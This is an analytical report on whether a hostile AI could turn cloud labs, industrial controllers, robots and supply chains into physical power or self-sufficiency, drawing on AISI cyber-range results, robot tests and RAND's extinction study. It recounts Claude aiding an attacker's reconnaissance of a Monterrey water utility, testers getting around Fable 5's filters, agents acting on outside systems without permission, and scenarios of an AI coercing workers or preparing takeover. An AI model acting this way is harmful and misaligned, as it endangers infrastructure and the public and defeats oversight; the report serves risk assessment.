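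The team kept GPT-5 from writing machine instructions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it could have. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. In one, GPT-5 called for more liquid than the wells could hold, and in the other, a unit conversion error left every well with nothing but two sugars. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models would probably do at least as well.

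AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives AI agents a larger role. The agents turn a plain-language request into a plan and coordinate the instruments that carry it out. In one demonstration they stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built the laboratory, prepared and restocked the ingredients, fixed a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals. Julius Lucks, who directs the planned laboratory at Northwestern, has nonetheless questioned whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight.

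### Who checks the customer and the order?

The main worry about cloud laboratories is that they could let someone without laboratory skills or equipment do dangerous biological work. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that they also complicate export controls. These controls mostly cover equipment, materials and knowledge that cross a border, but a cloud laboratory lets a foreign customer use equipment without moving it.

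The nearest model for safeguards is the trade in synthetic DNA. Sellers can compare each order with the DNA of dangerous organisms and check that the buyer is a real institution with a legitimate purpose. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) covers both kinds of screening. The March essay recommends that cloud laboratories do the same and also screen the experiment itself, because harmless ingredients can be used in a harmful procedure.

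It is hard to tell how far cloud laboratories already do this. They say that they review every planned experiment and can reject any that look illegal or dangerous, according to an article reposted by Softnews. None appears to have published how many orders it has refused or to have let outsiders test its checks. The automatic checks that companies describe in detail are mostly not meant to catch dangerous experiments. The software in the OpenAI experiment, for example, checked that the machines could run a design but didn't assess whether the design should be run. Turner makes the same distinction between operational safety and biosecurity.

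RAND's *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Epstein, Webster and colleagues, 2024) called for comprehensive screening of DNA orders. A RAND report from August 2026, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, argues that screening is not enough, because a determined group with enough resources can get around it. According to the report, someone who spreads a project over several AI models, DNA sellers and suppliers may look innocent to each of them. Only a shared monitoring system could connect the evidence, and no single company can build one. The same problem would arise if an AI divided its orders among several cloud laboratories, though there are so few of them that a shared system should be fairly easy to set up.

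The March essay argues that people exaggerate the danger. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year, and setting up a new experiment takes long discussions with staff, who would ask what it was for. Much of the work that worries biosecurity experts is also too varied for machines that do best at repeating one procedure thousands of times. The essay argues that contract research organisations, where people do the experiments by hand for a fee, are a greater concern. But it acknowledges a real risk that someone could use a cloud laboratory to collect data for making a pathogen more dangerous.

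The essay is probably right about the present, since a short menu and a suspicious engineer are good safeguards while orders are few. But these safeguards will weaken if the companies succeed, because Ginkgo wants customers to order through a web page without a long negotiation, and staff can't closely question thousands of customers. The essay appeared the month Ginkgo's service launched, before its use had grown.

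Customer checks would also miss a hostile AI that was designing experiments for an approved customer. Ginkgo says that leading AI companies, including OpenAI, use its laboratory to generate data. A hostile model working for such a company would already have an approved account, a budget and a plausible scientific purpose. Any protection would have to come from reviewing the experiments or from the AI company itself.

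According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent.

### What leaves the laboratory?

Most orders produce data and waste. If every well on all 580 plates in the OpenAI experiment had held a full reaction, the total would have been about 4.5 litres. At the yields typical of those plates, six months of work made roughly a gram of protein. That is plenty for measuring and comparing mixtures, but the process is unsuited to bulk production. The lab's machines also could not make a bolt or repair an adjacent cart.

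Small quantities are less reassuring in biology than in manufacturing, because living things can multiply. But a sample in a sealed plate does nothing until a person takes it out. Carriers also require special packaging and a declaration for infectious material, so whoever packs it has to know, or at least claim to know, what it is. An AI that wanted a sample delivered would therefore need one person to send it and another to receive and use it.

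## How well can today's AI systems operate such equipment?

To use most of the equipment in this inventory, a hostile AI would need one skill to get into the control system and another to operate the machine. Cloud laboratories are an exception, because customers don't have to break in and the laboratory's software and staff run the instruments. In mid-2026, the best AI models could sometimes break through a small, undefended industrial network in a simulation. They could also get an unfamiliar robot working within minutes, but they were clumsy with it. Apparently, no one has publicly tested whether a model could run a real plant it had never seen.

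### A simulated attack on an industrial site

The best public evidence on break-ins comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack or defence skills. One of them, Cooling Tower, requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model starts with network access and must find and exploit a chain of weaknesses in both IT and OT. Each of AISI's ranges ends when the attacker reaches a set goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment, and Cooling Tower's goal is presumably disruption.

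A second range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's office network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The table gives the results for both ranges.

| Model | Reported | The Last Ones (office network) | Cooling Tower (industrial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | April or May 2026 | 2 or 3 of 10, depending on the account | Not completed |
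| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5, early versions | June 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not completed, two of seven milestones |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7 of 10 | Not reported |

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part of the Cooling Tower range, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not complete the range either, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Soon afterwards, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the first success, by a newer version of Mythos Preview.

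Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. Three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The failure of Mythos 5, which did slightly better than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own cyber tests, is also hard to interpret. AISI's findings, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), include no strong conclusion about Mythos 5's ability to attack OT. The drop from three successes to none may be chance. If two equally capable models made ten attempts each and had three successes in total, one of them would have all three about one time in five.

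Later models are probably better at this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the office network but not on Cooling Tower. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the highest level of cyber capability in the company's risk framework. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also reports a sharp increase in ability, but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The June result for Mythos 5 is therefore a poor guide to what the best models could do by the autumn.

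### How much easier is the simulation than a real site?

The simulated networks are small. The range records signs of an intrusion, but no staff respond, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alert. The model also starts inside the network with a target already chosen, so it doesn't have to find a victim or break in.

Even basic defences make a difference. AISI built a third range, Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones but has antivirus software on every machine and other standard precautions. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all failed to complete it, though the best attempts came close, reaching step 21 of 23. AISI doesn't appear to have published results for a defended version of Cooling Tower.

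These caveats matter less for the most neglected equipment. Many exposed controllers have no defenders either, and the intruders in the US water attacks of July 2026 seem to have needed little more than default passwords, so an AI that fails at Cooling Tower might still be able to lock a small town out of its water pumps.

A 30% success rate is more useful to an AI that wants to cause trouble anywhere it can than to one that wants to stop a particular plant. The first could try 100 undefended sites like the simulated one and expect to succeed at about 30, while a failed attempt by the second might alert the plant's staff and end its chances.

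The models are also improving quickly at the narrower skills that break-ins require. AISI gives them self-contained security problems, measures each problem's length by the time a human expert needs to solve it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about sixfold a year. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

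The test behind this estimate can no longer measure the best models well, because only six of its problems take an expert eight hours or more, and recent models solve nearly all of those. AISI also warns that the trend doesn't show how models would do against defended, real-world systems. The trend is even weaker evidence of whether they could run a pump station.

### What Claude found at the Monterrey water utility

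An intrusion in Mexico provides some evidence from a real network. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and GPT models to help break into several government organisations there. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help with the files about a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious programs that the AI models had written.

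The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. Nothing suggests that the attacker was looking for industrial equipment. Claude nevertheless identified a server that linked the office network to the utility's industrial systems, worked out what it was for and singled it out as an important target. It read the manufacturer's documentation and tried to log in, but every attempt failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the industrial systems.

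Claude therefore supplied, within hours, knowledge that the attacker seems to have lacked. Dragos says this kind of search typically takes a person considerably longer. This weakens one protection for plants, since most intruders who break into an office don't recognise the industrial equipment connected to it. But running the pumps behind a server takes much more knowledge than recognising the server. Dragos saw no new techniques for attacking industrial systems and says that current models don't provide any.

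Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so its conclusion that firewalls and good passwords are no longer enough without monitoring suits its business. Its finding that AI added no new industrial capability is more believable because it does not help Dragos sell monitoring. The case ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the attacker presumably used a weaker model.

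Public models have since become harder to misuse in this way. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the public as Fable 5, with filters that redirect suspected cyberattacks to a less capable model. AISI's testers got around the filters for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to carry out a whole one. Such filters might also catch a hostile AI running on the company's own servers, but not a copy running somewhere else.

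A person chose the victims in Mexico, but AISI found that in 2026 AI agents in one of its own evaluations acted on outside organisations' live systems without permission. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that investigators found no real-world harm, so the agents presumably moved no machinery.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic has tested how well its models use a machine once they have access to it. In August 2025 it randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's handheld controller, then with its own control program, and finally without human steering.

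Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) compared two teams working with a robot, one with Claude and one without. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without it believed some wrong advice online, rejected the easiest method and still had no connection at lunchtime, so the organisers eventually gave them a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch a ball on its own.

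Anthropic had also checked whether its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the tasks alone. It could not, and it got stuck on the connection too.

Less than a year later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, and approved the model's commands and its moves from one task to the next. The times for Opus 4.7 are averages of three trials.

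| | Team without Claude, 2025 | Team with Claude, 2025 | Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 10 minutes |
| All five programming tasks before the final fetch | Not all completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Fetching the ball without human steering | Failed | Failed | Failed |

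The model was impressively fast, but it was competing with beginners. A robotics engineer who already knew the robot would have connected to it much faster than either team. The comparison also comes from the company that makes Claude, and it covers only one robot and a few tasks. Still, the improvement from failing to connect to finishing five tasks in 12 minutes is too large to dismiss on these grounds. Working out how to send commands to an unfamiliar machine would probably not be the main obstacle for a hostile AI that had gained access to it.

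In the final task, Opus 4.7 could move the robot behind the ball and line it up to push the ball home, but it controlled the pushes poorly. People using the handheld controller could control them after some practice. When they saw the ball roll off course, they related the error to their last push and adjusted the next one.

This weakness may not last. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could very likely do the same with more time and some supporting software.

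The company Andon Labs found a larger gap between models and people in a test it published in October 2025. Language models directed a robot vacuum cleaner on errands such as finding and delivering a packet of butter. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had particular trouble planning movements with several stages. Newer models would probably do better, but it is unclear by how much.

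Neither test required the model to control each motor. The robot dog's own software kept it upright and moved its legs, so the model only had to tell it where to go.

### Why reading the manual is not enough

A plant's documents list its pumps and valves, show how they connect and give the limits at which alarms sound. A language model can read all this in minutes. But running the plant also requires knowing how much and how soon the process will respond to a change. That depends on the length of the pipes, the wear on the valves, the weather and what the other machines are doing. Experienced operators learn much of how the process responds on the job, and some of that knowledge may never have been written down.

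Suppose, for example, that an operator wants to warm the water leaving a heater by 10 °C. Opening the steam valve by one percentage point warms the water by 1 °C, but the thermometer is far down the pipe and takes two minutes to show any change. An experienced operator opens the valve by ten points and waits.

A newcomer who doesn't know about the delay opens the valve by five points, sees no change and opens it five more points every 30 seconds. After two minutes the thermometer shows the first 5 °C of warming, which isn't enough, so the newcomer opens the valve a fifth time. Half a minute later the reading reaches the target and the newcomer stops. By then the newcomer has opened the valve by 25 points in total, so the water will end up 25 °C warmer instead of 10 °C. Every command was valid, and the manual might describe both the valve and the thermometer correctly without mentioning the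 delay.

Something similar happened in the first robot dog experiment, when the team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds. The command had no technical errors, but the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

A model can learn how a process behaves by trial and error, but this is harder in a live plant than in software. A model can correct a failed program and rerun it within seconds, whereas a large tank might take hours to respond to a change, and a bad guess can set off an alarm or trigger an interlock. In the protein experiments described earlier, GPT-5 could learn from tens of thousands of mixtures because a failed mixture did no harm and the staff wanted it to continue, but an intruder would have neither advantage.

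Old readings could replace some of this practice. Many plants store years of data, and an AI with access to that data could estimate delays like the one in the heating example. But the data mostly covers normal operation, because operators try to keep the process away from dangerous conditions. It would therefore be more useful for running the plant than for predicting exactly when something would break.

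A hostile AI could also practise on simulators. Anthropic describes how Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had a Claude agent emulate attacks on a physical model of a water treatment plant, so that defenders could find weaknesses they had missed. The laboratory's researchers gave the agent some ready-made tools, so this did not test what Claude could do unaided. A hostile AI could learn from such a model how treatment plants generally behave, but it would still have to learn how the particular plant it attacked differed.

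### How much skill does the AI need?

An AI could avoid much of this difficulty by relying on the automation already built into the equipment. A PLC can hold a tank at its set point without the AI knowing how quickly the tank fills. A docked drone flies its own route, and a robotaxi does its own steering. The AI only has to supply a sensible target. This doesn't help with tasks the controller isn't programmed to do, such as restarting a damaged plant in the right order.

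Disrupting equipment takes the least skill, as the attacks on pumps and freezers showed, and a mistake like the newcomer's with the steam valve would serve a saboteur's purpose. Keeping a plant running for the AI's own purposes would require detailed knowledge of the process.

For directed physical work, better reasoning may not be enough, because the AI also needs to know what is happening around the machine. It might write a good cutting program for the milling machine described earlier, but a blunt cutter or a loose block of metal could still spoil the part. A machinist might hear or see the problem, but an AI would notice it only if the machine had a sensor that could detect it and the AI could read that sensor over the network.

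## Could these machines keep running without human workers?

The machines of 2026 could not keep running indefinitely without human workers. An AI runs on chips in a data centre, and people repair the data centre, the power grid that supplies it and the factories that make its spare parts. Robots do some of this work, mostly moving and inspecting things, but they rarely repair anything without a person nearby. If everyone stopped working, an AI might last anywhere from hours to years, depending on what failed first. Researchers disagree mainly about how long AI will continue to depend on human workers.

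In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) sets a stricter standard than self-maintenance, which only requires machines to fuel, repair and replace themselves. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, calls AI systems self-sufficient if they could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would therefore need to expand their hardware as well as maintain it. Cotra counts the physical equipment as part of the test, so an AI that knew how to maintain a power station would fail if it had no robots there.

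### From the data centre to the mine

The table follows the chain outward from the chips. The times are rough, and each assumes that the other links keep working.

| Link | What people do | How soon their absence could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Fix leaks, replace pumps and filters | Minutes after the cooling stops |
| Backup power | Deliver diesel, service generators | A day or two after the grid fails |
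| Power lines | Repair storm damage, cut back trees, replace transformers | The next bad storm |
| Fuel | Run gas wells, pipelines and coal mines, refuel reactors | Days for gas, weeks or months for coal, up to two years for nuclear |
| Servers and cables | Swap failed parts, reconnect cables | Gradually, over years |
| Spare parts and new chips | Run and repair factories, mine raw materials | When the stock of parts runs out |

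A nuclear reactor would probably not run for two years with nobody in the control room, because some fault would trigger an automatic shutdown first. Solar panels need no fuel and can last 25 to 30 years, so a data centre with its own panels and batteries would not depend on two of these links. It would still need someone to replace the batteries and fix the cooling.

The chips themselves fail quite slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days, equivalent to about 9% of the chips per year. At that rate, even if every fault had destroyed a chip and nobody had replaced any, half would still have worked after about seven years. Training a model takes thousands of chips working together, but running a copy of the finished model takes far fewer, so an AI could keep running on the chips that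 still worked.

Few people work in a data centre once it is running. An analysis cited in Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* found that AI data centres typically employ 15 to 300 people, or about one for every US$33 million invested. Meta's US$50 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana should provide 7,500 jobs during construction but only 1,000 permanent ones.

Far more people work on the rest of the chain. The United States alone has roughly 120,000 workers who install and repair power lines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced AI chips, has more than 80,000 employees. Nobody appears to have counted the workers in the whole chain. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss how such a count might work, and Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

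### Can a robot replace a server or mend a power line?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, the other participant in that debate, argued in his newsletter Understanding AI that few if any robots had the agility and dexterity to fix overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. An AI that turned on people would therefore lose the workers who keep it running.

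This claim is now weakest on driving, since robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The rest holds up better, as Meta's data centres show. Meta uses a self-driving machine to move heavy server racks and a wheeled robot to track inventory at several sites, according to the technology site tbreak. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that Meta has also installed a mechanical finger that presses the power button on small computers when a person elsewhere gives the command.

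Robot repairs are still at the trial stage. For about a year, Meta has been testing two-armed robots on network cables in Iowa, with people supervising. To plug in a cable, the robot has to find the right port, insert the connector without damaging it and check that the connection works, as Infobae's *Meta estaría probando robots para reparar servidores y conectar cables* (2026) explains. In Ohio, Meta is testing a robot arm on a wheeled lift that reseats components, pushing them firmly back into their slots.

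TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* reports that the inventory robots can struggle with corners and cables. Their greyscale cameras can't tell a green indicator light from a red one, so people still have to make some checks. Workers also complain that the robots spend too long charging.

Accounts differ on a widely quoted estimate by one Meta employee. TechRadar reports that robots could replace 80% of human roles, while Infobae reports that they could replace 80% of the workload of some employees. The difference matters because a data centre where robots did 80% of each technician's work would still need technicians.

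Humanoid robots are even less ready. Hyperscale Data, a US company, plans to put 143 of them in its Michigan data centre for $13.4 million, about $94,000 each. The first 30 will mostly gather data and learn alongside people, according to ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД*.

Power companies and mines also still need workers on site. Drones routinely inspect power lines, but repairing a line usually takes a crew with a truck. Since 2024, West Japan Railway has used a large two-armed robot on a truck-mounted crane to trim branches and paint the supports of overhead lines, but an operator in the truck controls its arms. In Western Australia, driverless trucks haul iron ore under the supervision of staff in Perth, well over 1,000 km away, but mechanics at the mines still change the tyres and repair the engines.

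### Bodies, brains and the last one percent

Forecasts of when AI could become self-sufficient differ widely. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not by early 2036 and possible within five years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about why today's humanoids are not very useful. Cotra suspects that the software is the bigger problem, in which case better AI could make existing robots much more capable. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind, especially the hands, for much the same reasons that the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives. Meta's robots provide some evidence for each view. Better software might help them get around corners, but it can't enable their greyscale cameras to detect red.

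Lee's stronger point is that repairs could make a robot too expensive to use even if it does excellent work, for example if its elbow motor wears out after a week. Starship's simple delivery robots already worked well when Lee first saw them. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were not everywhere. He suspects that reliability, repair costs and low profits slowed it down.

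Profit matters less to a hostile AI than to Starship. Lee concedes that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoids could put up with weekly breakdowns by constantly repairing or replacing the robots. But he thinks it would need far more, because the jobs are so varied and spread out. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables and deal with problems at a particular mine in Chile. Robots might do 99% of a job, but a person has to be there for the rest.

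Chip factories, like the plants described earlier, depend on unwritten knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn it by reading and experimenting. Her reply is plausible for chip factories, because demand for chips is enormous. It is weaker for small suppliers of valves or chemicals, which have less reason to pay for such training, so she expects general-purpose robots to do the work there.

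Cotra also considers a weaker milestone, in which people wearing cameras and earpieces do the remaining physical jobs under an AI's direction. Lee agrees that this could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks the arrangement would need tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse. If the number needed fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to coerce or recruit that many.

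### Would anyone notice the preparations?

An AI that wanted to drive humans extinct would first have to replace their labour, or it would stop running once they were gone, as Cotra points out. With ordinary technology, the replacement would include robots, mines, power stations and chip factories. Building these would take years and be hard to hide, so people would have time to respond.

In replies to readers of Understanding AI, Lee considers an AI that has a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers and wants to build a robot army. A large factory usually needs a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The human workers would eventually realise what they were building, and some would report it. Building on a remote island would require ports and airports first, and the deliveries would attract attention.

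These obstacles apply much less to robots with a legitimate use. Companies would want to buy machines that maintain data centres or power lines, and Meta is already paying to test some. An AI could wait while people built the infrastructure for their own reasons. Everyone would see the robots, but that would not necessarily make anyone suspicious.

### Could a few robots rebuild from scrap?

Some people doubt that an AI would need a complete industry before it acted. If people were gone, their cars, tools, solar panels and computers would remain. A capable robot could build a second, cruder robot from salvaged parts. The two could then build two more, and after 20 doublings there would be about a million. The machines would need only enough salvage to last until they could make new parts.

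The usual objection is that each copy would be worse than the last. A robot made from car parts would be less precise than the factory-built one that assembled it, and building it would wear out the original. If joint looseness grew by 10% per generation, it would be about 2.6 times as great after ten. Eventually the robots could no longer assemble a working joint.

This decline isn't inevitable, though. Toolmakers can produce a very flat metal surface without copying a flatter one. They compare three plates in pairs and scrape down the high spots. Human industry reached its present precision from much cruder tools. But that took skill, measuring instruments and a lot of time, and the first robots would have to make similar progress before they broke down.

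Chips are a harder problem. The most advanced ones require lithography machines, which use light to print tiny circuit patterns on silicon. One such machine has about 100,000 parts from a worldwide network of suppliers. An AI that needed only a few chips might instead draw the patterns with a beam of electrons, a simpler method that is far too slow for mass production. It would still need pure silicon, clean rooms, chemicals and many other specialised machines.

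Salvaged chips would keep the robots running for a while, perhaps a decade or more if the robots stored them well. How long depends partly on how many chips it takes to control each robot, which nobody knows for a robot this capable. The salvage plan therefore can't be ruled out in principle, but it requires a robot that can strip a car, build a motor and repair itself, and no robot in 2026 comes close to that.

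### How fast could robots build more robots?

The most detailed recent estimate, Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), assumes this problem is solved. Binder assumes AI that can do any human work at a competitive cost, and argues that such AI could also operate robots. He then uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Making steel, for example, takes ore, electricity and machinery, and making machinery takes steel.

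From these tables he calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they produced. If g is the amount of new equipment added each year, after replacing what wears out, as a fraction of the existing stock, then:

doubling time = ln 2 / g

An economy that grows continuously doubles every year if g is about 0.69. Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could roughly achieve this. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output and lacks the workers to staff many more factories. Robots would remove the labour limit. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

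His other assumptions lengthen the doubling time but leave growth very fast. With construction delays included, the doubling time is still well under two years. It would be 20 months if the economy reinvested only half its output, and closer to two years without fossil fuels. Growth would start more slowly because few autonomous robots exist today. Overall production would take several years to double the first time, and electricity generation would take about four.

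In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about this work. According to a note on a forum repost of the interview, Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, since the result depends mostly on the assumption that AI and robots can do all the work.

Binder considers an economy in which people still have to do one task in 20. He argues that it could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, because everyone could move to those remaining tasks. That argument holds if people cooperate, but if a hostile AI has lost its human workers, one essential task that no robot can do might be enough to stop the whole economy.

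*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from today's factories and assumes that people run them. It estimates that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, a broader count than the 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world's entire supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

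Building a new factory takes six to nine months at best in China and usually over two years in Western countries. If demand suddenly surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff, not counting the people who make the parts. Robots could eventually do some of this work, but the estimate mostly leaves that out.

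### What would change the answer?

Self-maintenance would require robots that can do general repairs, enough of them to cover the whole chain, and the ability to make their own parts. A simple condition connects the three:

L × (1 − u) ≥ B

- L is the number of hours a robot works before it wears out.
- u is the share of those hours it spends repairing robots and running everything else the AI needs.
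- B is the number of robot-hours it takes to make a replacement, including mining the materials and making the parts.

Suppose a robot lasts 10,000 working hours and spends 70% of them on upkeep, leaving 3,000 for building a replacement. If a replacement takes 2,000 hours, the fleet can grow, but if it takes 4,000, the fleet will shrink until nothing works. Today no number of robot-hours is enough, because the work includes tasks that no robot can do.

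Better hands and software would let machines do more tasks, while more durable motors would raise L and reduce the time spent on repairs. Lee would change his mind sooner if cheap, reliable humanoids spread quickly, even with poor hands, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain and track how many people it still needs. She also warns that an advanced AI might bypass robots by developing tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee thinks that could take decades, and none of the machines in this inventory can do it.

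## Do the existing machines add up to physical power or only to the power to disrupt?

In 2026 the machines could cause widespread disruption, but they could do only a little directed physical work and could not maintain themselves. An AI that controlled all of them could cut off water, power and transport for millions of people, but it would still need human workers to keep its servers running. Researchers disagree about how much protection this dependence gives. Some think an AI could get workers by paying, deceiving or threatening people, and disruption would give it something to threaten them with.

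### Four tests for each class of machine

The table grades what each class could do once an AI controlled it, regardless of how hard gaining control would be. "Yes" means an attack, test or accident has shown the effect. "Plausible" means the hardware could probably produce the effect but nobody has shown it. "Limited" means people would have to do part of the job. No class can sustain itself, so the last column also lists something people would have to supply.

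| Class | Stop a process | Cause lasting damage | Do directed physical work | Sustain itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial controllers | Yes | Yes | No | No, needs grid power and repairs |
| Solar inverters and appliances | Plausible | Plausible | No | No, needs replacing after some years |
| Factory robots | Yes | Plausible | Limited | No, needs new materials and tools |
| Warehouse robots | Yes | Yes | Limited | No, needs goods and repairs |
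| Household robots | No | No | No | No, needs cleaning and repairs |
| Humanoid robots | Plausible | Plausible | Limited | No, needs a charged battery every two hours or so |
| Cars, trucks and tractors | Yes | Yes | No | No, needs fuel or charging |
| Robotaxis | Yes | Plausible | Limited | No, needs a staffed depot |
| Civil drones | Yes | Plausible | Limited | No, needs a new battery within weeks at most |
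| Military drones | Yes | Yes | No | No, most fly only once |
| Cloud laboratories | No | Limited | Limited | No, needs fresh ingredients |

Stopping a process is the easiest test to pass. Intruders stopped water pumps in July 2026, a system failure stranded robotaxis in Wuhan, and mere reports of drones closed Gatwick airport. Household robots fail this test because hardly anyone depends on them. Inverters and appliances get only a "plausible" rating because researchers have simulated using them to cause a blackout, but nobody has done it.

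The "yes" grades for lasting damage rest on a few cases, including the Iranian centrifuges, the French freezers and a warehouse fire that began when three robots collided. Cars got a "yes" because researchers disabled a Jeep's brakes and it slid into a ditch, but that doesn't show anyone could do the same to a million cars. A cloud laboratory could cause lasting damage only if someone took a dangerous sample out of the building.

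The grades for directed work are the most debatable. A milling machine can cut a part to an intruder's design, a robotaxi can carry a parcel, and a cloud laboratory can run an experiment that an AI has planned. This is physical work, but people load the machines, unload them, or both.

Combining the machines would probably not fill these gaps. Suppose an AI wants to make a metal bracket and install it in a building across town without human help. A milling machine cuts the bracket, and a humanoid robot unclamps it and carries it to a robotaxi. The robotaxi drives to the building, where a second humanoid takes the bracket out and bolts it to a wall. If each of these six steps worked nine times out of ten, the whole plan would work about half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), and today's humanoids would probably do much worse at unclamping and bolting. The AI would also need to control a milling machine,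 a robotaxi and two humanoids in the same city, with the humanoids already in the right places. Humanoids are so rare that there may be no city where this is possible.

### What would an AI need to cause human extinction?

The table's last column matters most for the worst outcome, human extinction. In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could cause it. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, without considering whether it would want to.

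They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. They could not rule out extinction through engineered pandemics or through industrial gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does. But they thought either would be "immensely challenging" for an AI to bring about and could not happen by accident.

According to the study, an AI would need four things to succeed:

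- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without human support

An AI that lacked any of these would fail. With the machines of 2026, it would lack the last one.

Controlling the key physical systems also takes more than breaking into a controller. The climate scenario, for example, would take a few hundred megatons of gas. Making 300 megatons in ten years would require over 80,000 tonnes a day. An intruder could change the settings at an existing chemical plant but couldn't make it produce more than its equipment allows. People would have to build new plants and supply them with raw materials for years without asking what the gas was for.

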